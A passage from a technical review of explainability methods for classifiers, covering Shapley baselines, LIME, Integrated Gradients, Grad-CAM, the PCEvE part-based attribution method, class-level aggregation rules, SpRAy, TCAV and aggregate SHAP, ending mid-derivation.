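PCEvE uses a baseline that varies from image to image. Marginal filling draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the visible values. Conditional filling draws only values that fit the visible ones, which requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. If the features are independent, the two methods give the same result. For a linear model, marginal filling gives the same result as a baseline set at the average.

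Using a baseline takes little compute, but the explanation depends on which baseline is chosen. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Each feature contributes 0.5 relative to the baseline (0, 0), but relative to (1, 0), the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Both explanations are correct because each describes the change from a different baseline.

The choice between marginal and conditional filling is more disputed. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features are always equal in the data and average zero. At (1, 1), marginal filling gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.5, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$.

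Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, observed this in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Marginal filling gave body mass index no importance. Conditional filling gave it some, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. They conclude that marginal filling is right for explaining a particular model, and conditional filling is right for using the data to learn about the world.

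They support each half of this conclusion with an experiment. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed their highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal filling. This result was nearly guaranteed because the model was linear in the log-odds, and for a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly the change that this step produces. In the second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and conditional filling found more of the 40. This was partly because the model tended to pick one gene out of a correlated group. Marginal filling also did better when the model was trained to spread its weights over such groups.

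Critics usually object that marginal filling creates impossible inputs. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output for implausible combinations of features has little practical relevance. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found conditional filling highly sensitive to sparse data and sometimes counterintuitive. Users' preferences don't settle the matter, because analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found explanations clearest when the method drew every missing feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

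For images, the harm from unnatural filling can be large. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Shapley values computed from such outputs would credit those patches with evidence they do not contain. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacked-out pixels could make LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

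Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Realistic filling.** *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses a generative model to paint plausible content into the gap. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours the same approach because masks and blurs produce unrealistic images. The risk is that the generative model paints hair back where the hair was, so the part never really disappears.
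- **Leaving patches out.** Vision transformers process an image as a list of patches, so a user can drop patches from the list instead of painting over them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this substantially reduced the distortion.
- **Correcting the output.** Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear correction to the logits, so that predictions on masked inputs better match those on the originals. This is cheap and needs no access to the network's interior, but the attributions then describe the corrected model.

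The average pixel is a defensible filling for PCEvE on drawings but a weaker one for the car photographs. Repeating the calculation with a second filling would show which bars depend on this choice.

### LIME, gradients and Grad-CAM

LIME also covers parts of an image, usually automatically found patches of similar pixels, which it fills with their mean colour. It runs the model on randomly chosen masked versions and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP, a variant, chooses the weights so that the same kind of fit gives the exact Shapley values when applied to all masked versions.

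Gradient methods are much faster, because one backward pass through the network gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. But they can miss a feature that matters if a tiny change in it has no effect. For example, suppose a model outputs $x$ when $x$ is below 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output by 1.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input:

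$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. Much like Shapley values, the attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ but depend on the baseline.

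Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. It adds up that layer's activity maps, each weighted by its average gradient for the chosen class, to produce a coarse heat map. Lee and colleagues compared it with PCEvE on a few images. For one figure from the autism task, Grad-CAM highlighted the face, eyes, mouth and hands, while PCEvE ranked the face first and the eyes second. PCEvE's histogram is easier to read, but the comparison does not show which method is closer to the network's computation.

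Such methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means two explanations put the features in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

### What one explanation leaves open

Even exact Shapley values leave out most of the information from the masked runs. In the example with hair, eye and nose, they reduce eight logits to three bars. A second network that always added 3.5 for hair and 1.5 for the eye, with no extra point for the combination, would produce the same bars. A reader who has only the bars could not tell the two networks apart, even though with the hair covered the first network's logit would be 1 and the second's would be 1.5.

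Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this kind of ambiguity into a general theory. They start from a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ to which the user knows the model belongs, such as all decision trees. After seeing the prediction for an input $x_0$, the user can rule out every function that gives a different output there. The explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ may rule out more:

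$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

The test for whether this helps uses a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the functions in the second set can produce fewer output patterns on the sample than those in the first. Otherwise the user has learned nothing certain about how the model treats other inputs.

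| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| Shapley values, marginal filling | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor: a rule under which most inputs share the label | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
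| Counterfactual: an input with a different label | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth, or all of these functions if it is the nearest such input |

The result for Shapley values is the least obvious, because they depend on much more than the model's outputs near $x_0$. With marginal filling, they depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled input in a tiny region where no input shares a feature value with $x_0$. It can therefore give the sampled inputs any outputs and still have the same Shapley values at $x_0$. A tree of limited depth doesn't have enough branches to isolate every sampled input this way.

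Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations of the same kind, provided that the anchors don't overlap. Collecting local explanations may therefore not be enough to understand a complex model.

However, the theorems set a demanding standard because they concern what a user can rule out with certainty. A trained model is also rarely as erratic as the deep trees in the proofs. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work, and they accept that local explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data. They object to relying on such explanations where people need guarantees, for instance to contest a decision. They suggest giving users additional information, such as a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

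The theory covers tables of features, so it does not apply directly to PCEvE, but one of its results involves a similar difficulty. If all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, Shapley values with marginal filling can be uninformative even for simple functions, because they also depend on the function's outputs away from the diagonal, where there are no data. PCEvE's bars likewise depend on the network's outputs for drawings with blank rectangles, and these outputs may reveal little about its behaviour on real drawings.

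### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A correct explanation of one model need not hold for another that makes the same prediction. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four types of model based on decision trees and one linear model, logistic regression, on 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. Thackshanaramana then computed Shapley values only for the test inputs that all five models labelled the same way, about 68% of the total.

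The rank correlation of the attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the linear model. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the main reason for a "high risk" label was prior convictions with one tree-based model and age with logistic regression, so a defendant's explanation would depend on which model the court used.

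Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model. A linear model cannot represent interactions, such as experience mattering more for people with more education, while trees can. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Thackshanaramana suggests. The study computed Shapley values with different software for each type, and the tree version can fill in left-out features differently from the linear one. When LIME explained both types on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the decrease to LIME's use of linear approximations, but a difference in how the software filled in features could also have contributed.

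A further experiment compared pairs of models trained on the same data. Two tree-based models that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of exactly 1.000, probably because the seed had no effect and the models were identical. This result is therefore weak evidence of how much models of one type can differ. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.552, and pairs of one tree-based and one linear model averaged 0.369.

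The models also agreed only on the label. One model's score may have been barely above the threshold for "high risk" and another's far above it, so different explanations are not surprising. Each explanation can be right about its own model, but it would be a mistake to treat either as the reason the defendant is high-risk.

The same thing happens with drawings. For male figures, the feet were most often the largest contributor in EfficientNet-B1, but the ears were in DenseNet-121, which is about as accurate.

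Thackshanaramana suggests checking each input by averaging the rank correlations between the explanations of several models that give it the same label. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same datasets as the results, so they may work less well on other data. The check also requires several trained models, which a developer usually has while choosing between them but an outside auditor may not.

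## Combining explanations across a class

Averaging the heat maps of all the images in a class, pixel by pixel, is the simplest way to explain the class, but it rarely works because the same pixel shows different things in different images. A network may recognise some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, the average of such heat maps highlights only the centre of the image.

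Explanations therefore need a shared vocabulary before anyone can combine them. This can consist of named parts, as in PCEvE, concepts such as "striped", or a network's own neurons. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) wanted to match a heat map of the white wing patch on one bird with a map of the same patch on another bird in a different pose. They started with a separate heat map for each neuron, about 8,000 per image for a medium-sized network, and condensed the most important of these into ten. They then described each of the ten by how closely it resembled each neuron's map. Two maps that resemble the same neurons' maps probably show the same feature, wherever it lies in the image, so a clustering program can group them. The program found at most seven groups per class. The groups have no names, so a person still has to look at examples and work out what they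 have in common.

### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use named segments. For each image they need a heat map, which can come from any method, and a set of masks, each marking the pixels of one named thing, such as "eyes" or "watermark". If $A_{xy}$ is the heat map's value at a pixel and $M_i$ is the set of pixels in segment $i$, the segment's score is

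$$|\bar a_i| = \left|\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M_i} A_{xy}\right|.$$

The resulting Segment Attribution Table has a row for each segment, with its score, its rank within the image, its size and its position.

Dividing by the number of pixels favours small segments with strong attributions. A 50-pixel eye with an attribution of 2 per pixel scores 2, while a 5,000-pixel body with 0.1 per pixel scores 0.1, although the body's total is five times as large. The table also lists the total, so a reader can check for this. Taking the absolute value after averaging lets positive and negative attributions cancel out, which gives segments that contain both a low score. The absolute value also hides whether a segment supported the class or counted against it.

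Different images contain different segments, so Hinns and Martens offer two ways to average a segment's score across images. Relative aggregation includes only the images in which the segment appears. Absolute aggregation includes all images and gives the segment a score of 0 wherever it is missing.

Suppose 20 out of 100 horse photographs have a watermark, which scores 10 in each of them, and the mane scores 5 in all 100. Relative aggregation ranks the watermark first, by 10 to 5, while absolute aggregation ranks the mane first, by 5 to 2. Relative aggregation is better for finding rare shortcuts, but it can rank a segment that appears in a single image first because of one odd heat map. Absolute aggregation favours common segments and can place rare ones far down the ranking. Hinns and Martens therefore print the number of images beside each segment's name.

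Absolute aggregation also favours segments that are easy to detect, because it treats overlooked segments as absent. Hinns and Martens compared six heat-map methods on 100 photographs of chihuahuas and found much agreement, but they warn that this agreement can be misleading. All six methods used the same segments, so a segment that the segmentation program often missed would rank low whatever the heat maps showed.

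The choice of segments also affects what the explanation can show. For the chihuahuas, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic regions, edited the list and used the segmentation program to find them. The most influential segments were all on the dog's face, and the eyes ranked first. If the network had relied on something missing from the list, such as a sofa, the table would have had no row for it.

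Tables that include the background can show when a model relies on it. Hinns and Martens trained one network on photographs of actions in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls, and another on a more varied set. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to the rock, water or sea, but the person came first in only one of the six rankings. Hinns and Martens also planted watermarks in zebra photographs to test the tables against a known answer.

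### Class-level PCEvE

Lee and colleagues take the part with the largest Shapley value in each drawing and count how often each part comes first. For drawing $i$, the winning part is

$$k_i^* = \arg\max_k \psi_k(x_i),$$

and the class-level bar for part $k$ is

$$I_k = \frac{\text{number of drawings that part } k \text{ wins}}{N_c}.$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of drawings in the class. If hair comes first in 60 of 100 drawings, its bar is 0.6.

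The table lists the parts that came first most often. A dash marks a result that Lee and colleagues did not report.

| Class | EfficientNet-B1 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female figure | hair | hair | hair |
| Male figure | foot | ear | foot |
| Drawn by a girl | hair | – | – |
| Drawn by a boy | eye | – | – |
| Autism | face | – | – |
| Typical development | face | – | – |
| Cab | door | door | wheel |

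The networks' explanations match for female figures but not for male figures or cabs, so a class-level explanation, like a sample-level one, may hold for only one network.

In the autism task, the face ranks first for both classes. The histograms show that it matters somewhat more for typical development, but they do not show what about the face separates the two groups. "Face" here means the head without the eyes, nose, mouth and ears. This region is much larger than an eye or a nose, and its size alone may raise its rank.

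The histograms leave out misclassified drawings, so they show nothing about the network's errors. If a network treats long hair as a sign of a female figure, for example, it will misclassify many male figures with long hair, and the male histogram will leave out those drawings. A separate histogram for the misclassified drawings would show which parts contributed to the errors.

### Votes, means and ranks

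PCEvE's class-level histogram counts the drawings in which each part contributes most, regardless of the margin. This can change which part ranks first. Suppose that in six of ten female drawings the hair contributes 0.51 to the logit and the foot 0.49, while in the other four the foot contributes 0.9 and the hair 0.1. The ear contributes 0.5 in half of each group and −0.5 in the other half.

| Rule | Hair | Foot | Ear | Top part |
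|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote (share of first places) | 60% | 40% | 0% | hair |
| Mean rank (1 is the highest) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | hair |
| Signed mean | 0.346 | 0.654 | 0 | foot |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.346 | 0.654 | 0.5 | foot |

Hair ranks first slightly more often than the foot, but the foot adds more to the logit overall. The mean rank takes account of second and third places but ignores the distances between them. The two means differ only in how they treat the ear, which has a sizeable effect on every drawing but raises the logit as often as it lowers it.

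A single drawing with a very large bar cannot dominate a vote, but a vote is unstable when parts are nearly tied. If each of the hair's bars fell by 0.03, the hair's share of the vote would drop from 60% to 0, but its mean would fall only from 0.346 to 0.316. A vote can also go to a part with no effect, because a bar of 0 is the largest when all the other bars in a drawing are negative.

The signed mean has a property that the other rules lack. Let $v_i(S)$ be the logit of drawing $i$ when only the parts in $S$ are visible. Because Shapley values are linear,

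$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi_k(v_i) = \psi_k\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right).$$

The left side is the average of the bars for part $k$. The right side is the Shapley value of part $k$ for the class's average logit, computed by covering the same parts in every drawing at once. The signed mean is therefore an exact Shapley explanation. By the efficiency axiom, the mean bars add up to the rise in the average logit when all the parts become visible. In the example, this rise is 0.346 + 0.654 + 0 = 1.

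The vote and the mean of absolute values do not explain the average logit. If we replaced the ten drawings with ten identical ones in which the hair contributes 0.346, the foot 0.654 and the ear 0, covering any set of parts would change the average logit by the same amount as before, provided the contributions add up. An explanation of the average logit should therefore stay the same. The signed mean does, but the foot's share of the vote rises from 40% to 100%, and the ear's mean absolute value falls from 0.5 to 0. Both rules depend on how the drawings differ from one another, and the average logit contains no information about that.

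It makes sense to report the signed mean with the mean of absolute values. A large gap between them, as for the ear, means the part supports the class in some drawings and counts against it in others. The averages should use the original bars. If each drawing's bars are first divided by the largest one, as in Lee and colleagues' sample histograms, their mean is no longer a Shapley explanation of the average logit.

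### How many images a vote needs

A vote share from a sample of images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the share and $n$ the number of images. For a share of 50% among 50 images, this is about 7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 64%. Comparing two parts is harder still, because a vote for one is a vote lost to the other. If hair has 50% of the votes and eyes have 40%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, more than the lead itself.

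This matters most for the autism task, which has only 100 drawings. If the two classes are the same size, each histogram has at most 50 votes. Every child drew at least two figures, so the votes are not independent. If both drawings by a child always gave the same winner, 50 drawings would be only as informative as 25, and the standard error would be 10 points. The votes also come from five separately trained networks. The SCAT histograms are much more reliable because the test set has 2,800 drawings. With about 1,400 per class, the standard error is at most 1.3 points.

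These figures cover only the choice of images. Training the network again could change the histogram by more.

### Classes that a network recognises in several ways

A histogram with a 60% share for hair and 40% for eyes could mean that the network has two ways of recognising female figures, or that hair and eyes are nearly tied in every drawing. Clustering the explanations before summarising them can distinguish these cases.

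*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in the class. The paper uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.
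2. Shrink all the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Cluster the heat maps by similarity.
4. Find the clusters that are well separated and look at examples from each.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain the clustering in more detail. One common measure of the similarity between heat maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

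$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Pairs that are not near neighbours get 0. If $S$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the next step is to find the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S.$$

If the heat maps formed three groups with no similarity between them, exactly three eigenvalues would be 0. With real data, the three smallest eigenvalues are only close to 0, and a jump from the third to the fourth suggests three clusters. The eigenvectors of the smallest eigenvalues give each heat map a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary clustering method can then use these coordinates to group the heat maps.

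The best-known result concerns horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. SpRAy found four ways in which a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, recognised them. One group of heat maps marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two groups marked a source tag, a small piece of text in the corner of the photograph, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

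Heat maps alone would be weak evidence that the classifier used the tag, but the paper also reports tests on altered images. Cutting out the tag lowered the score for "horse" considerably, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a separate neural network trained on the same collection.

That network had a different shortcut. It needed square inputs, so preprocessing padded the images at the borders, and in aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy revealed that the network used this pattern to recognise aeroplanes. People who had looked through heat maps from all 20 classes had missed it.

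SpRAy groups heat maps by the location of their bright regions, regardless of what those regions show. Hinns and Martens note that a watermark in varying positions would therefore probably produce several clusters instead of one. The horse result supports this, since the source tag formed two clusters. Using named segments avoids the problem. Another option is to cluster attributions from deeper layers of the network. Delzer and Bender note that different concepts are usually easier to tell apart in those layers, even if they overlap in the image.

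SpRAy works well in an easy case. Delzer and Bender show an example with handwritten digits in which half the zeros are red and all other digits are white. The zeros fall into two clear clusters, those the network recognised by colour and those it recognised by shape. In Delzer and Bender's main experiments, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. This is a serious limitation because the images that most need attention may form a very small group.

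With many classes, nobody can inspect every cluster. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scored how cleanly the clusters in each class separate, and used the scores to look for possible shortcuts in ImageNet. A clean split is only a reason to look more closely, since a harmless difference, such as ships with and without sails, could also produce one.

PCEvE could cluster drawings without the problem of position, because the bar for hair refers to hair wherever it is in the drawing. Clustering would be easy because each drawing has only seven bars, and a separate histogram for each cluster would show whether a class contains different kinds of drawing.

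### Summaries as rules, events and intervals

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, list the different ways of recognising a class as separate rules. People label the parts in a small share of the images (15% in two of the datasets), and a program transfers the labels to similar images by matching the network's internal features. For each image, a search then finds small sets of patches that are enough for recognition. With everything else blurred, the network must still give at least 90% of its original score, and no smaller selection from the set may do so.

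Replacing the patches with part names turns each set into a rule, such as "head, wing and beak". The program picks the rule that covers the most images, then the one that covers the most of the remaining images, and so on. The result is a list of alternative rules, any one of which is enough. Unlike a single average, this list can show that a network recognises some birds by the head and wing and others by the head and tail.

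The shares that Rathore and Tadepalli report may understate how many images a rule applies to, because an image that fits several rules counts only towards the first. The shares also depend on the transferred labels, which were right for 84% of segments on average. If errors were independent, three labels would all be right only about 60% of the time. Rathore and Tadepalli also acknowledge that the same explanation may hold for several classes.

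For time series such as heartbeats, the shared vocabulary can consist of events. Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, describe each series by its rises, falls, peaks and troughs. They fit a simple linear model around each of 15 or 30 series per class to estimate which groups of events matter, and merge similar groups from different series. The importance of merged group $j$ is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |M_{ij}|},$$

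where $M_{ij}$ is its importance in series $i$. This is the rule that Ribeiro and colleagues used for features, with the same loss of direction as any sum of absolute values. The method then selects series that together cover the most important groups and reports the average timing and size of their events. In spectra of coffee beans, for example, high peaks in one region were typical of the explanation for Robusta, while lower peaks and troughs were typical for Arabica.

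Mekonnen and colleagues report that merging the groups more aggressively did not make the explanations less faithful. They measured faithfulness by the average fit ($R^2$) of the linear models around the selected series, which ranged from about 0.50 to 0.83. But those models are fitted before merging, so merging could affect this average only by changing which series the method selects. The stable scores are therefore little evidence that the merged summary is faithful. For instance, if merging combined rises at two quite different times, the average time might describe neither.

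In *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) summarise classes in tabular data. They start with formal explanations, each a minimal set of features that provably guarantees the model's prediction for one sample. The class-level explanation contains every feature that appears in such a set for any training sample the model assigns to the class. Clustering then gives an interval of typical values for each feature.

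This union does not record how often each feature matters, so a feature that matters for one sample counts as much as one that matters for thousands. Adding samples can lengthen the list but never shorten it. The guarantee also covers only each sample's own values, not the intervals, so a new sample could fall inside every interval and still belong to another class.

Jemaa and colleagues use the summaries to detect samples altered to fool the model. They flag a sample if the features in its explanation are unusual for its predicted class or have values outside the intervals. On network traffic records, this caught 1,731 of 2,821 successful alterations, or 61%. They do not report a false alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how useful the detector would be.

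### Measuring a concept directly

The methods above all combine explanations in terms of pixels, parts or features. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method of Kim and colleagues, instead measures how a class responds to a concept that the user chooses. To find out whether stripes matter for zebras, the user follows these steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and random images, and record the activity of one layer of the network for each.
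2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept vector $v$.
3. For each zebra image $x$, calculate how the zebra logit responds to a tiny step in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x))\cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h$ computes the zebra logit from it.

4. Report the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

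The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes, and it may need only a few examples. With 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tested.

TCAV covers all images with the chosen label, including the misclassified ones that PCEvE's filter would remove. Including them helps to explain errors. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates more severe disease scored relatively high. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, and a doctor who saw the result wanted it to rely less on these aneurysms for grade 1.

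Even a meaningless set of images produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They keep a concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the score they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

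A variant compares the concept with random ones. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes training more vectors, each to separate one random set of images from another, and then testing whether their average score differs from the real concept's at a threshold of $p < 0.01$. The average for random concepts is often very close to 0.5, but it is safer to measure it than to assume that value.

Neither test is very strict. With 500 runs, even a trivial difference can be significant. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. The runs also share the same concept images, so the test does not show whether another set of striped images would give the same result. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the t-test accepted every meaningless concept in its experiment, because it underestimates how much the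 scores of random vectors vary. The paper instead uses a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images many times to find what scores arise by chance, and which accepted none of the meaningless concepts.

Another weakness of the score is that it counts only the sign of $S(x)$ and ignores its size. If $S(x)$ is tiny but positive for every zebra image, the score is 1. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting signs also makes the score unstable. More example images make the concept vector more precise, but if the true value of $S(x)$ is 0 for a zebra image, the smallest error still decides the sign. The sign for that image therefore remains random however many examples the user collects. Since all the zebra images share one concept vector, many signs can change together.

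They replace each vote of 0 or 1 with

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of $S(x)$ that results from uncertainty about the concept vector. A value 0.1 standard deviations above zero then counts as 0.54 instead of 1, and a value two standard deviations above zero counts as 0.98. If the errors are normally distributed and both signs are equally likely beforehand, this is the probability that the concept raises the logit for that image.

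According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the usual way to make the score more stable is to divide the random images into groups, train a vector with each group and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single vector with all the random images instead. In their model, a suitably adjusted soft vote using that vector has the same expected value as the average over groups, and its variance is no larger.

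The soft vote reduces the instability but does not remove it. For an image on which the concept has no effect, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples there are. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the coin flip. The soft vote also measures how certain an effect's direction is, not its size. With enough examples, $\tau(x)$ becomes so small that even a negligible positive effect counts as almost 1. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude. The average of $S(x)$ over the class would do so, much as the signed mean does for PCEvE's bars.

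## Explaining a whole task

At the task level, PCEvE adds up the class-level histograms:

$$T_k = \sum_{c=1}^{C} I_{k,c}$$

Here $I_{k,c}$ is the class-level bar for part $k$ in class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. Using this sum, Lee and colleagues found that hair ranks first in both gender tasks, classifying the figure and classifying the child who drew it, while the face ranks first in the autism task.

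Every class has the same weight in this sum because each class's histogram adds up to 1, regardless of how many drawings the class has. Suppose hair contributes most in all 900 drawings of one class, and the foot contributes most in all 100 drawings of another. Hair and the foot then each have a task-level bar of 1. Counting drawings instead would give hair 90% and the foot 10%.

Weighting classes equally helps explain how the network recognises each class, especially if the class sizes reflect only what the researchers happened to collect. Weighting classes by their number of drawings helps explain what drives most of the network's decisions, provided the dataset has the same mix of classes as the inputs the network will receive in use. If the mix differs, researchers can weight each class by its expected share of those inputs. For example, if half the drawings in a dataset come from children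 with autism, but only 5% of the children who take the test in a clinic have it, the weights would be 0.05 for the autism class and 0.95 for the other class.

Keeping only the correctly classified drawings may also affect the weights. If $N_c$ still includes the misclassified drawings, each class histogram adds up to that class's accuracy instead of 1. A class with 90% accuracy would then have 1.5 times the weight of a class with 60% accuracy.

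The histogram doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' claim that hair is the most discriminative part, because a part that raises both logits equally can still rank first. A better test would count how often each part ranks first for the difference between the logits.

### Contributions that cancel out

Most task-level explanations average attributions instead of counting how often each feature ranks first, so the signs matter. Suppose again that the model is $x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. An input belongs to class A if $x_1 = 1$ and to class B if $x_1 = -1$. Each feature's attribution is its value.

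| Feature | Mean in class A | Mean in class B | Mean over the task | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The signed mean over the task makes $x_1$ look irrelevant because its contributions in the two classes cancel out. The mean of absolute values avoids this, but it gives $x_2$ the same score, although $x_2$ is unrelated to the class. Of these scores, only the class-level means differ between the two features, so they are useful to include beside any task-level ranking.

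This cancellation can occur in any model. A feature's signed mean is its Shapley value for the model's average output. With conditional filling, the average output over all the data is the same whichever features are known, so every signed mean is exactly 0. The same happens with marginal filling if the features are independent. PCEvE mostly avoids the problem because it explains a different logit in each class. For example, hair can raise the female logit in female drawings and the male logit in male ones.

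Researchers therefore usually average absolute values. The standard tool is SHAP, a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for single predictions. According to *$\phi$-Table* (2025), the common result is a ranking of features by the size of their effects, without the direction of each effect or any measure of uncertainty. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) still ranks features this way, for three types of model, and combines the three rankings into one.

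Absolute values prevent cancellation between inputs, but the terms averaged in a Shapley value can also cancel within a single input. Amoukou and Brunel point out that a Shapley value averages what a feature adds to many different sets of other features, and these amounts can have opposite signs. A feature that affects the output can therefore have a value of 0, and taking the absolute value doesn't change that. Shapley values for explained variance don't have this problem, because learning another feature never reduces the variance explained.

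### Zero on all the data

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature and treat features with low averages as unimportant. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines whether a low average guarantees that a feature is safe to discard when the SHAP values use marginal filling, as they usually do. A feature is safe to discard if the model's output on the data never depends on it once the other features are known.

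A model's output can depend on a feature even if the feature's average SHAP value is exactly 0. In one counterexample, the data lie on a ring in a plane and the output depends on both coordinates, but the SHAP value of the first coordinate is 0 at every point of the ring.

Four points are enough to show how this can happen. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and let the model be

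$$f = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

At each of the four points, the output equals $x_1$. The model's average output is 0. To find the SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1, 0), consider the two orders in which the features can become known:

- If $x_1 = 1$ comes first, marginal filling draws $x_2$ from the data. Half the time $x_2$ is 0 and the output is 1. Otherwise $x_2$ is 1 or −1 and the output is −3. The average is −1, so $x_1$ adds −1.
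- If $x_2 = 0$ comes first, the average output stays at 0. Adding $x_1$ then raises it to 1, so $x_1$ adds 1.

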